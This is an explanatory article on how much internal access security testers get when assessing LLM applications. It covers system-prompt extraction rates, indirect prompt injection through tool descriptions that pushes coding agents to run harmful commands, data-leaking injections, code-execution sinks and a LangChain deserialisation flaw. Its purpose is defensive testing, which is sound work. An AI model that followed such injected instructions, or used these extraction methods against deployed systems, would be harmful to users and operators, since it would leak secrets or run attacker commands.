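# Black-box, grey-box and white-box access in security assessments of LLM applications

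## The parts of an LLM application and the three levels of access

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in text and produces text. An LLM application is a product in which ordinary software sends text to an LLM and displays or acts on the output. Customer-service assistants, coding tools and document-search systems are common examples. Companies that run these applications hire security testers to look for weaknesses before attackers do, and each company decides how much of its application's internals the testers may see.

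Testers use three terms for the level of access a client gives them. With black-box access, a tester uses the running application as an outsider or ordinary user would and has no internal information. Grey-box access adds some internal material, such as notes on the architecture. White-box access covers everything the client controls, including source code, configuration and logs. The terms come from software testing, but researchers who study language models have since given them other meanings, so a client and a tester can agree on a "white-box assessment" and have different work in mind.

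### One request from start to finish

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a useful invented example. A financial advisory firm runs an assistant with a store of documents, a record of each customer's past conversations, and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Suppose a customer asks this assistant to move some savings into a bond fund.

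The message first reaches the orchestration code, the software that assembles the model's input, reads its output and determines what happens next. This code identifies the customer, fetches the earlier conversations and loads the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application places before the user's text in each call to the model. The client could give a tester the code, the text of the system prompt and any template that sets the order of the input's parts.

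The next step is retrieval, in which the code searches the document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Here the passages might come from fund brochures and the firm's rules on which products suit which customers. Before that, someone loaded the documents, and software split and indexed them. *AI security testing*, a chapter of guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), treats ingestion, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and output as separate layers to test. The client could hand over the retrieval settings (which stores the code searches, how many passages it takes, whose permissions it applies), a list of the sources that feed the store, and a copy of the store.

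The code joins all of this into one long text, together with the tool schemas. A tool schema gives the name, purpose and parameters of a function the model may call. A tester who can read the assembled text knows exactly what the model received for that request. Unless the application logs the text, it usually disappears when the request ends. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it as the second most volatile kind of evidence in an AI system, after the contents of the processors' memory.

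The code then calls the model, which usually runs on an outside provider's computers. The client can tell the tester which model, version and settings it uses, but it usually cannot hand over the model's internals: the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and the gradients (measures of how a small change in those numbers would change the result). A client can provide these if it runs a model with published weights on its own machines.

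The model's output may be prose for the customer or a structured request to call a function, in this case the one that executes transactions. The orchestration code parses the request, runs the policy checks and, if they pass, calls the firm's transaction system with the firm's credentials, so the model itself does not move money. The relevant materials are the tool schemas, the code behind each tool, the permissions attached to the credentials and the rules in the policy checks. The code often feeds the tool's result back to the model, and the cycle repeats several times before the model gives a final answer.

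Finally, the code filters and formats the answer, and the customer's browser displays it. The filter settings and display code matter to a tester because OWASP counts insecure handling of model output among the key threats to such systems. A browser that treats the output as code rather than plain text can run something harmful. If the developers have enabled tracing, the application also writes a trace, a step-by-step record of the run's inputs, retrieved passages, tool calls, safeguard decisions and outputs. The firm may hold similar traces from its own evaluations, the tests its developers run before a release.

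A black-box tester sees only the message, the displayed answer, the timing, and any visible effect, such as a changed balance.

Joining everything into one text creates the weakness most particular to these applications. The model receives the firm's instructions and text written by strangers in the same form, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text from a user or document that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, which OWASP says testers should also simulate, the attacker is typically someone other than the current user and plants the text in material that the system will later insert into the model's input, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output. At the advisory firm, one altered brochure could steer the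 advice for every customer whose question retrieves it. From the outside, bad advice caused by the brochure looks much like bad advice caused by the model or the system prompt, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call separating such causes the central difficulty of black-box analysis.

### Penetration tests and scoping

Much of the testing that clients commission is penetration testing, in which testers try, with permission, to defeat a system's security features. In the 2014 revision of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53A), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that the testers simulate a given class of attacker, work under agreed constraints and use the documents that such an attacker would probably have. NIST presents the test as a way to understand the system better, uncover weaknesses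 and estimate how much effort a break-in would take. It says that a penetration test of a complex system is not a means of verifying the system's security features.

Scoping is the agreement, before testing starts, on what will be tested, for how long and with what access. NIST asks for a scope to define at least the environment, the attack surface, the attackers to simulate, their objectives, the level of effort and the rules of engagement. For the advisory firm, a scope might name a test copy of the assistant as the environment, its chat window and document upload as the attack surface, an ordinary customer as the attacker, an unauthorised transaction as the objective, ten working days as the level of effort, and a ban on touching real accounts as a rule of engagement.

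NIST's publications differ on how much testers should know in advance. The *penetration testing* entry in its online glossary gives seven definitions, including one in which assessors use "all available documentation", source code included, and another in which they mimic real-world attacks. The agency's catalogue of security controls leans towards giving testers more knowledge. Its text, as reproduced in *NIST 800-53 CA-8* by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a cybersecurity research group, describes a standard method that starts with an analysis "based on full knowledge of the system", then lists potential vulnerabilities, and finally tests which of them an attacker could exploit. Starting from full knowledge is better suited to finding where the weaknesses are, including those a patient attacker would reach later, whereas a test limited to an attacker's documents estimates what that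 attacker could do in the time allowed.

### The older definitions

NIST equates black-box, grey-box and white-box testing with basic, focused and comprehensive testing, respectively. Basic testing "assumes no knowledge of the internal structure and implementation detail" of the thing being tested, focused testing requires "some knowledge" of them, and comprehensive testing requires "explicit and substantial" knowledge. These definitions appear in NIST's entries for *black box testing*, *focused testing* and *comprehensive testing*, and their wording comes from the current, fifth revision of the assessment guide.

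NIST's 2014 revision also specified which documents testers use at each depth. For a software mechanism, basic testing uses a functional specification, which states what the mechanism should do. Focused testing adds limited architectural information, such as the high-level design, and comprehensive testing adds the detailed design and the source code. Basic testing can show that controls exist and are free of obvious errors. Focused testing gives more grounds for confidence that they work as intended, and comprehensive testing also gives grounds for confidence that they do so consistently over time.

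The first tester in this scheme has the functional specification. Many black-box testers of LLM applications never receive one, so they have to guess whether an odd answer is a fault or intended behaviour. NIST also treats depth separately from coverage, which is how many parts of a system the testers examine and which ones. For example, a team could read all the code behind one of an application's ten tools without examining the other nine.

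*Introduction to General Testing Approaches*, a chapter of US guidance on testing voting machines, points out that "black-box" and "white-box" describe the strategy for choosing tests rather than the tests themselves. The same input counts as black-box testing if it was chosen from the specification, and as white-box testing if it was chosen because a reviewer found an unused block of code that it would exercise. For the financial assistant, a tester might send a very long message because customers sometimes do, or because they saw in the code that long conversations push part of the system prompt out of the model's input. A tester with the second reason expects trouble and knows what to look for in the result.

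### Two meanings of "white-box"

In application testing, the box is the client's software. Jisc, the British technology body for universities and colleges, uses the terms this way in its *Penetration testing* guidance, where a white-box test gives the testers full information and a black-box test presumes an attacker with no privileged knowledge.

In machine-learning research, the levels of access refer to access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines white-box access as full access to activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) towards an objective the evaluator chooses. This definition does not include access to the surrounding application's source code. The paper's definitions draw on earlier work by Casper and colleagues on the limits of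 black-box audits.

The two meanings are independent. A tester with every file the advisory firm owns may still have only black-box access to the provider's model, sending text and reading the replies like any other customer of the provider. Conversely, a researcher with the full weights of a published model may know nothing about a particular product that uses it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with their hypothetical case, in which the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm's investigators have the prompts, document store, traces and policy logs. They can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. Only the provider, which has the training records, can link the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Although the case measures nothing, it accurately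 shows that full access to an application lets a tester establish whether the parts outside the model are at fault, but not identify a cause inside the model.

### Three published schemes

Three publications from 2026 sort access into levels, each for its own purpose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigations after an incident, reserve "white-box" for access to weights, training data and the training pipeline. They class access to prompts, logs, retrieval stores, tool-call traces and orchestration settings as grey-box. By that standard, a firm that gives a tester all its files is still offering grey-box access.

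Charnock and colleagues write about outside evaluators who check new models for dangerous capabilities. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate dimensions, then combine them into three Access Levels. At the lowest level, evaluators get black-box use of the model and "minimal" information, which already includes the system prompt. They can also switch off the input and output filters, so even this level is generous by the standards of penetration testing. Evaluators learn the architecture of the software around the model only at the highest level.

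*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. Its black-box, gray-box and white-box levels describe access to the model, and each level includes the access of the one before it. Source code, documentation, logs and training details fall into a separate category, "outside-the-box", which an auditor may have with or without the others. This separation is an advantage because it makes it possible to describe an auditor who has the code but not the weights.

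| Material | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Grey-box | Access Level 1 (lowest) | No level stated |
| Orchestration design or code | Grey-box | Access Level 3 (highest) | Outside-the-box |
| System logs | Grey-box | No level stated | Outside-the-box; samples count as gray-box |
| The model's written reasoning | No level stated | Black-box, Access Level 1 | Gray-box |
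| Fine-tuning on the tester's own data | No level stated | Grey-box, Access Level 2 | Outside-the-box |
| Full activations | White-box | White-box, Access Level 3 | White-box |

The papers agree only on the last row. Even the model's written reasoning, the intermediate text it generates before an answer, is classified differently: one paper treats it as black-box material, and another published the same month treats it as grey-box.

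When a client commissions an assessment of its own product, the application-testing sense of "white-box" is the practical one because it describes what the client can provide. From here on, white-box access therefore means access to everything the client controls, which does not necessarily include the model's weights. The term "model internals" refers to weights, activations and gradients.

### Why access is patchy

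Real engagements do not always fit these levels, even when the terms are clearly defined. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that their levels are a coarse shorthand and that access is often fragmented. For example, an investigator may have logs but no system prompts, or transcripts of calls to the model but no retrieval store.

The reasons are mostly practical, since the materials are kept in different places and owned by different people. Developers may keep the system prompt in a configuration service where product staff can edit it, in which case a copy of the code repository does not include it. Logs hold customers' personal data, and a privacy officer may refuse to release them to a tester who already has the code. Some logs do not exist because nobody turned logging on. An outside company may run one of the tools and have no contract with the testers. Clients also make deliberate choices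 about what access to give. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to give different levels of access on different dimensions, and they warn that one kind of access does not substitute for another.

A description of evaluators' access should also include how much time they had. Charnock and colleagues observe that extra documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

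Two assessments of the advisory firm's assistant can both be correctly labelled grey-box and still find different weaknesses. A team with the orchestration code but no logs can read the policy check that guards transactions and find a path around it, but cannot tell whether the check ran last Tuesday. If a second team has only the logs, it can see that the check ran on every recorded transaction, but it cannot find a path around the check that no customer has yet taken. A reader who knows only the grey-box label would take the two reports as equivalent. With a plain list of each team's access, such as "code at a stated version, no system prompt, no logs, ten days", the reader can work out which weaknesses each team could have found.

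## The system prompt: read by the tester or guessed from outside

The system prompt is usually the quickest to read of the materials a client controls, because it is plain text and often no more than a few pages long. Outsiders can also recover some of it, and sometimes nearly all of it, by questioning the application, which they can seldom do with source code or logs. A client may therefore see little point in handing it over, but the recovered text can replace the original only if it is accurate enough for the tester's purpose.

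### What a tester learns from the text

A typical system prompt gives the model a role, lists subjects to avoid and sets the format of any answer that other software will parse. Some prompts contain much more. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its 2025 list of the ten main risks to LLM applications, gives examples that include passwords and access keys, the type of database behind a tool, a bank's daily transaction limit, the permissions of an administrator account and the criteria for refusing a request.

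Suppose the advisory firm's prompt contains a rule that no customer may move more than £5,000 a day, an instruction to follow the suitability rules in any retrieved document, a required format for transaction requests, and an access key for a market-data service. The tester most needs to know whether anything besides the model enforces the £5,000 limit. If the policy checks enforce it, the line in the prompt only spares customers a failed transaction. If they don't, the limit is only an instruction to the model, and anyone who can redirect the model by prompt injection can exceed it. The prompt gives the tester a list of rules to check, but to find out whether the limit is enforced, the tester has to read the policy checks or try an over-limit transaction in a test copy. OWASP considers the real fault to be leaving authorisation to the model, which makes an application insecure whether or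 not anyone outside reads the prompt.

The instruction about suitability rules shows that the developers trust text from the document store and want the model to obey it. The model could therefore treat an altered brochure as if it were the firm's own policy, so the tester will want to know who can add documents. The required format shows what the orchestration code parses, and so which malformed requests are worth trying. The presence of the access key in the prompt is already a finding, and the firm should remove the key from the prompt and issue a new one.

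A tester who has the whole prompt can also see what it lacks, such as instructions for handling text written by third parties. A tester who has recovered only a fragment from outside can confirm that the prompt contains those lines but can't rule out others.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of recovered system prompts, uses the term "prompt rot" for stale references and contradictory directives, which it treats as technical debt, meaning maintenance that developers have put off. The firm's prompt might still name a tool that the developers removed last year, or forbid product recommendations in one paragraph and ask for them in another. When two instructions conflict, the model may follow different ones at different times. A tester who has read both can write tests that target the conflict, whereas an outsider sees only the inconsistent behaviour.

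A tester who has read the system prompt still has to run the application, several times for each rule, to see how reliably the model complies, because the prompt records only what the developers asked for. The stored file may also differ from what the model receives. For example, if the orchestration code adds a paragraph for wealthy customers, a tester who has only the file will not see it.

### How outsiders recover a prompt, and how well

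An outsider can ask the model to repeat its instructions, openly or under some pretext. A slower approach is to ask the application many questions, note where it refuses and infer the rules from the refusals. OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the restrictions this way without seeing the prompt's wording. Some outsiders don't need to question the model, because volunteers maintain public collections of leaked prompts and some prompts are included in software that users download.

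Professional testers use the same approaches. Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies*, the published method of a penetration testing company, has testers probe for the model's implicit rules and boundaries, and later try to make it disclose its system prompt. Cobalt asks clients for architecture diagrams, API documentation and "other relevant details", but does not mention the prompt. If the client does not include it, the testers spend paid hours reconstructing a text that the client could have sent them.

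Recovering a system prompt from outside often looks easy. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) tested the top-ranked GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT shared through OpenAI's store. One basic request got 80.2% of them to produce a system prompt. The researchers then tried twelve more elaborate methods on the rest. Three never worked, while the best worked on 84.2% of these remaining GPTs. A tester who tries a few well-known methods without success therefore has little evidence that the prompt is safe.

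These figures measure how often a GPT produced a prompt when asked, but a model can produce a convincing system prompt that it never received. Wu and colleagues checked accuracy separately by rebuilding some of the GPTs, attacking the copies and comparing the output with the text they had put in. They report that the methods recovered information accurately. They could not make the same comparison for the original GPTs because they did not have the actual system prompts.

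*Just Ask* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy on a real product. xAI has published the system prompt of its Grok models, so the researchers could compare their recovered version with the official one. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the two had a semantic similarity of 0.89, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1. The recovered version reproduced the structure of the policy section and included details of xAI's products and a design principle about truthfulness. The researchers also compared their results for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with prompts that others had obtained by taking apart its downloadable package. Extraction worked at the first attempt on 85% of the models.

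A similarity of 0.89 measures how close the two texts are in overall meaning, not the share of rules the researchers recovered. Two long texts can score very high even when one lacks the single line about transfers. Part of the gap may also come from edits xAI made between publishing the prompt and the test.

Most products have no official text to compare a recovered prompt with, so *Just Ask* accepts content that recurs across attempts. This removes random inventions, but not a wrong guess that the model repeats. The paper also cites the layout of the recovered prompts, which matches the one known to be common in commercial products. This evidence is weaker, because a model inventing a prompt would probably imitate the same layout.

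*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) points out that earlier attacks treated the prompt as a simple string of text, but real prompts can resemble programs, with branching logic and tool schemas. The study tested extraction on increasingly complex prompts, from synthetic ones to those of commercial services. Extraction worked worse as prompts became longer and more structured, and worse still when the attacker could see only part of the output. It drew on public collections of leaked prompts, which contain only prompts that someone has already recovered, so its results for commercial services may be too favourable to the attacker.

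An outsider's copy of the prompt may therefore be incomplete or partly invented, and it may be out of date, because developers can change a prompt at any time. These defects matter much less to an attacker, who needs only a copy good enough to make an attack work, than to a tester. To report that the £5,000 limit appears in the prompt and nowhere else, a tester needs the full current wording.

### How much the prompt helps an attack

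Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains from an imperfect copy of the system prompt in *QueryIPI*. They studied coding agents, which are assistants inside programming software that write code and run commands on the user's computer. In the attack, a form of indirect prompt injection, the attacker adds a malicious tool to the agent's environment and hides instructions in the tool's description. The aim is to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user has asked for. This is difficult because the description competes for the model's attention with the user's request, the system prompt and the descriptions of all the other tools.

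The real products have graphical interfaces that are awkward to automate, so the researchers built simulated versions of five of them: Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf. They used the products' leaked system prompts and tool definitions, and ran every simulated agent on the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet. An automated search then produced the malicious descriptions. One language model drafted them, another scored how close each came to making the agent run the command, and the search revised the best draft for up to 20 rounds. The search tested the drafts on two, four or eight sample user requests, called training queries.

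A drafting model that can read the agent's system prompt can fit the description to those instructions and, after a refusal, look for the rule responsible. Without the prompt, it has only the refusal to work from. Reading the prompt helps a human tester in the same way.

For each agent, the researchers tried ten commands with ten user requests each, for 100 test cases. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack reached its stated goal. With the full internal prompt, the average rate was 70% after two training queries, 82% after four and 87% after eight. The researchers then repeated the two-query version with no internal prompt in one condition. In another, they used publicly available prompts that were related but not identical to those of the simulated agents, as if the attacker had found old versions online.

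| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Related public prompts | Full internal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

On average, the related prompts were as useful as the exact ones. They gave better results on three of the five agents, probably because of chance in the search rather than because inaccurate information helps. An old copy from a public collection can therefore be enough for an attacker.

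The results behind the 20% average range from 0% to 61%. The highest is for Cline, which is open source, so its prompt may have been in the drafting model's training data, although the experiment did not test this. The average describes one automated method working without the information it was designed to use, so it is not a general estimate of what outsiders can achieve. Handwritten tool descriptions from an earlier paper reached 50% on the same simulated agents, but that paper is also the source of the leaked prompts, so its attackers were not uninformed.

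Xie and colleagues also tested their most successful descriptions, made with the full prompt and eight training queries, on the five real products. The average success rate fell from 87% to about 50%, which they attribute to undisclosed defences and to differences between the simulations and the products. The handwritten descriptions had a 2% success rate. The study compared full, related and no prompts only on the simulated agents, so it is unknown how much having the prompt helps on the real products.

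Changing the model weakened the attack further. When the researchers ran the simulated agents on GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without redesigning the descriptions, the average fell to 26%, and on Copilot it fell from 85% to almost nothing. A tester who has the exact prompt but tries the attack on a different model from the client's could badly underestimate the risk, so the client should supply its model's name and version along with the prompt.

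### Knowing only names

Smaller pieces of inside knowledge have had much smaller effects. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test environment in which an agent handles email, messaging, travel bookings and bank payments while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. In one experiment, with an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the injected message addressed its target either in neutral terms or by the name of the user, the model or both. The names were sometimes wrong.

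In June 2025, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. They used the same environment's banking tasks, also with GPT-4o, but the attacker's goal was instead to obtain personal data that the agent had seen while working.

| Names in the injected message | Success rate, Debenedetti and colleagues | Success rate, Alizadeh and colleagues |
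|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In the 2024 experiment, getting both names right raised the success rate by 1.9 points. That is about 12 of AgentDojo's 629 security test cases and could be chance. But a wrong name cut the success rate by about half. An outsider who had to guess the names therefore did better to leave them out, and inside knowledge helped mainly by removing the risk of a wrong guess.

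In the later study, two correct names raised the success rate by 4.1 points, an increase of about a third from a low starting rate. Wrong names lowered it by only 1.6 points, so the large drop seen earlier with wrong guesses did not recur in the new setting. The banking set has only 16 user tasks, so a few cases could account for any of these differences.

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that attacks benefit only marginally from side information about the system or the victim. *QueryIPI*, where the average rose by about 50 points, appears to contradict this, but its attacker had an internal prompt containing the agent's rules and tools. Debenedetti and colleagues gave the attacker only two names, which reveal nothing about either, and put them into a fixed message. The search in *QueryIPI* used the prompt to write and rewrite the attack.

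The attacks also placed their text in different locations. In AgentDojo, the attacker's text is in data that the agent has to read to complete its task, so a generic message already works nearly half the time. In *QueryIPI*, the text is in the description of a tool that may be unrelated to the user's request. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which messages designed for task data almost never succeeded in tool descriptions. Inside knowledge is likely to matter most where a generic attack fails.

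### Success rates and vulnerabilities

These percentages measure how often attacks succeed, not how many vulnerabilities there are. All 100 test cases for one simulated coding agent exercise the same weakness: the agent can follow instructions in a tool's description and run commands as a result. A rise from 6% to 93% on Cursor means the attacker exploits this weakness more reliably. A tester needs only one success to report it, and the client would fix the same thing at either rate.

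At low success rates, though, access to the prompt can determine whether a tester finds the weakness at all. If attempts were independent, which is only roughly true here, ten attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one success at Cursor's 6% rate and about a 10% chance at Trae's 1% rate. With the full prompt, two attempts on Trae would have a 93% chance. On Windsurf, the search succeeded in 43 of 100 cases with the prompt and in none without it, so a tester relying on the search without the prompt would have reported nothing.

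### Whether a prompt should be secret

Even where releasing internal material is practical, some clients guard the prompt because they regard it as intellectual property, and some because they rely on its secrecy as a defence. Wu and colleagues describe the prompts of popular GPTs as proprietary and warn that leaks allow others to clone a product. They propose adding a passage to the prompt that includes a copyright notice and instructs the model never to reveal the rest. On rebuilt GPTs, this passage cut the rate of successful extraction from 96.3% to zero. But the researchers tested it with the same attacks as before, and an attacker who knew about the passage could design new ones against it. They call such measures proof-of-concept mitigations.

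OWASP says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. It argues that the real harm usually comes from underlying weaknesses, such as a transfer limit that only the model enforces, rather than from disclosure of the prompt's wording. It recommends keeping credentials out of the prompt, enforcing permissions in ordinary software whose decisions are predictable and auditable, and having an independent system inspect the model's output.

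The 2026 edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) says draws on thousands of real-world incidents, widens the category. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the entry is now called "hidden context exposure" and also covers developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of it. SC Media's summary says hidden context should not be the "sole" security control for authorisation or policy enforcement, which still allows prompt instructions as one layer among several.

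The severity of a leaked prompt therefore depends on what the prompt contains. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security-training company, rates such leaks from informational, when the text holds no secrets and no security logic, to critical, when it holds credentials or when authorisation depends on the text staying secret. A tester who has extracted only half a prompt cannot rate the leak with much confidence, because the other half may contain credentials.

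In *QueryIPI*, the attack worked 20% of the time without the system prompt and 70% with it, so hiding the prompt does make attacks harder. However, the result with related prompts considerably weakens the case for secrecy, because hiding the prompt helped only as long as nothing similar was public. There may be no similar public prompts for a bespoke product such as the advisory firm's assistant, so secrecy could protect it for longer than it protects a famous coding agent. That protection still ends once someone extracts the prompt, which usually took one attempt in *Just Ask*.

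Some developers do not keep their system prompts secret. xAI has put Grok's on GitHub, and anyone can read Cline's instructions because Cline is open source. Outsiders could also read the prompts for Anthropic's Claude Code from the package that users install. These examples show that a company can run a major product with a public prompt, but not that doing so is safe. The simulated Cline was the easiest of the five agents to attack when the attacker was not given the prompt. A general chatbot's prompt also probably contains less that an attacker could use than the prompt of an assistant that moves customers' money.

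A company's commercial reasons for not publishing its prompt apply less strongly to sharing it with testers bound by a confidentiality agreement. A client who wants to know how exposed its prompt is can have the testers spend a day or two trying to recover it from outside, then give them the real text. Comparing the recovered version with the real one shows how much an outsider could learn and how much the model made up. The testers can then use the real text for the rest of the engagement to check whether the application's other controls hold against someone who knows the prompt.

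## Orchestration code: following model output to where it takes effect

Reading the orchestration code is the most direct way to learn whether anything besides the model enforces the advisory firm's £5,000 daily limit. The code also determines how much harm a bad answer can do. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) concludes that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an existing vulnerability rather than creating one. The vulnerability is in a component, such as a database or a web page, that treats the model's output as safe.

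Reviewers look for such routes with taint analysis, a technique from ordinary application security. They mark data that an outsider can influence as tainted, follow it through the program, and look for places where it reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink, without an adequate check. Tainted data in an ordinary web application starts with what users type. Reviewers of an LLM application also have to treat the model's output as tainted, because anyone who can influence the model's input may be able to influence its output.

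### Tracing by hand

The reviewer begins by finding every call to a model. Searching for the names of providers' libraries catches many of them, but developers often wrap these calls in their own functions. For *TaintP2X*, a system presented in April 2026, He, Wang and colleagues compiled 97 known ways of calling a model, then used a language model to find the wrappers. Across 4,772 open-source repositories, they found 95 genuine routes from model output to a sink. Searching for the known calls alone would have found 79, missing about one in six.

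The reviewer traces each call backwards to list the outside text that enters the model's input. At the advisory firm, this text includes the customer's message, passages from brochures, results from tools and notes saved from earlier conversations. The reviewer records who can write to each of these sources, since each is a possible entry point for prompt injection. The reviewer can set aside any call whose input is entirely fixed text written by the developers.

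The reviewer then traces the model's output forwards to the places where it takes effect. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) is a rough guide to where to look. It identifies 41 vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through a model, drawn from 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components.

| Where the model's output takes effect | Vulnerabilities |
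|---|---|
| Code or an expression that the application executes | 20 |
| A database query | 7 |
| A tool that the model selects or supplies with arguments | 7 |
| A web page or other display | 4 |
| Software that parses the output or passes it to a handler | 3 |

About half of the 41 were rated critical. The components came from a platform that pays researchers to report flaws, so the counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look. They may differ for private applications such as the advisory firm's.

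Sometimes the output goes to another model. In that case, the reviewer treats the second model's output as tainted too and continues the trace.

Finally, the reviewer reads the checks between the model and each effect. These checks can be inadequate, as two cases from He and colleagues show. One component of ComfyUI, a visual tool for building AI workflows, executed Python code written by a model after rejecting any code that used certain banned functions, but the list omitted some functions that can write files. The coding tool gpt-engineer checked how each file path began, to confine a model's edits to one folder. It did this before working out where the path led, so a path could pass and still lead outside the folder. An outside tester who saw either tool block a few attempts could reasonably have concluded that the control worked.

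### A branch that few requests reach

Suppose the advisory firm's assistant can estimate the annual charge on a customer's holding. Almost all of the firm's funds charge a percentage, but a few old ones use a formula, which the system prompt tells the model to copy from the brochure.

```
function estimate_charge(customer, fund, message):
    passages = search_brochures(fund)
    reply = ask_model(system_prompt, passages, message)

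    if reply.type == "percentage":
        rate = to_number(reply.value)      # rejects anything else
        return customer.holding * rate / 100

    if reply.type == "formula":            # a few old funds only
        return run_as_code(reply.value)

    return "Please contact an adviser."
```

The last function call passes the model's text to an interpreter that will run any program, not just arithmetic. Anyone who can influence the model's reply, for example by editing an old fund's brochure, may be able to run code on the firm's server.

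A black-box tester sees only an amount in pounds. The application is unlikely to reach the second branch unless the tester asks about one of the old funds, and when it does, the amount will usually be correct. A test copy with only a few sample funds may not include any old ones.

A tester with grey-box access to the system prompt learns that some funds use formulas and can direct tests at them. The prompt does not show whether the application evaluates a formula with a simple calculator or a full interpreter. An architecture diagram might show only a box labelled "charges".

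A white-box tester can see from the code that the application runs the formula without checking it and that brochure text enters the model's input. The tester can confirm the flaw in the test copy with a harmless expression and recommend a function that performs only arithmetic. Even if the model does not produce the expression during the test, the tester can report the unchecked call.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw of this kind in a popular open-source agent, an application in which the model chooses and calls tools. One of the agent's three tools, a document search with permission checks, ran part of its input as code, but only if the input contained a particular marker. A tester who had not read the code would have had little reason to include that marker. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

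### Effects that the tester's own session does not show

Unlike rare branches, background jobs often cannot be reached from the chat window. Suppose the firm has a model summarise the day's complaints every night for a page that only staff can see. A customer can influence the summary but cannot see it. If the code does not encode the output (convert characters that have a special meaning to browsers so that they display as plain text), a complaint could cause a script to run in an employee's browser.

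Missing encoding is easier to find when the tester's own browser displays the result. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration in which DeepSeek's chat page ran a script the model had just produced. Include Security's *LLMs in Applications*, a testing company's guide to scoping, recommends asking where an application sends or stores generated content and whether a browser displays it. The client's developers may know, but reading the code is a more reliable way to find out.

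A call to a second model can also be invisible to an outsider. The firm's code might use a cheaper model to summarize each long conversation, then add the summary to the customer's next one. An outsider who had planted an instruction in the first conversation might notice the assistant behaving oddly a week later, but would struggle to work out why. The reviewer can see in the code that the summary returns to the model's input and whether anything checks it first.

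Error handling is hard to test from outside because the tester first has to cause the error. OWASP recommends testing failures such as tool errors, partly completed tasks and model inputs that have reached their maximum length. A customer cannot easily make the firm's policy-checking service time out, but a reviewer can read in the code whether a timeout stops the transaction or lets it proceed unchecked, and can force one in a test copy.

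### Flaws in frameworks

Outside testers also have difficulty telling which libraries an application uses, and in which versions. Much orchestration code relies on ready-made libraries called frameworks, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, and a flaw in one can affect many of the applications built on it.

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early systematic search for such flaws. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, traced calls in the source code of 11 frameworks, from the functions that application developers use to functions that execute code. They found 20 vulnerabilities, 17 of which the frameworks' developers confirmed. They then tested 51 potentially affected applications and successfully attacked 17 of them. An application built on a flawed framework is not necessarily exploitable, because random variation in the model's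 replies, defences against malicious prompts and isolation of the running code can all prevent an attack.

A more recent case is CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in LangChain's core library, which developers downloaded tens of millions of times a month in late 2025. A researcher at Cyata (2025), an AI security company, reported the flaw that December, having found it by reading the code backwards from a sink. The sink was deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from saved text, and the researcher looked for ways an attacker could control that text.

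LangChain marks its saved objects with a reserved label, and its loading function rebuilds labelled items as objects. The saving function should have altered any ordinary data that contained the same label, but it did not, so the loading function could mistake that data for an object. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model produce metadata containing the label, which LangChain would later rebuild as an object during routine work such as streaming events, logging or storing message history. This could leak access keys and other secrets from the server's settings. Under some conditions it could also lead to code execution, although the researcher did not find a direct route.

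The flaw had been in the library for two and a half years. Cyata says this is partly because missing code is hard to notice, particularly when the reviewer is studying the loading function and the omission is in the saving function. A black-box tester would have had to guess both the label and that the application would later reload the data.

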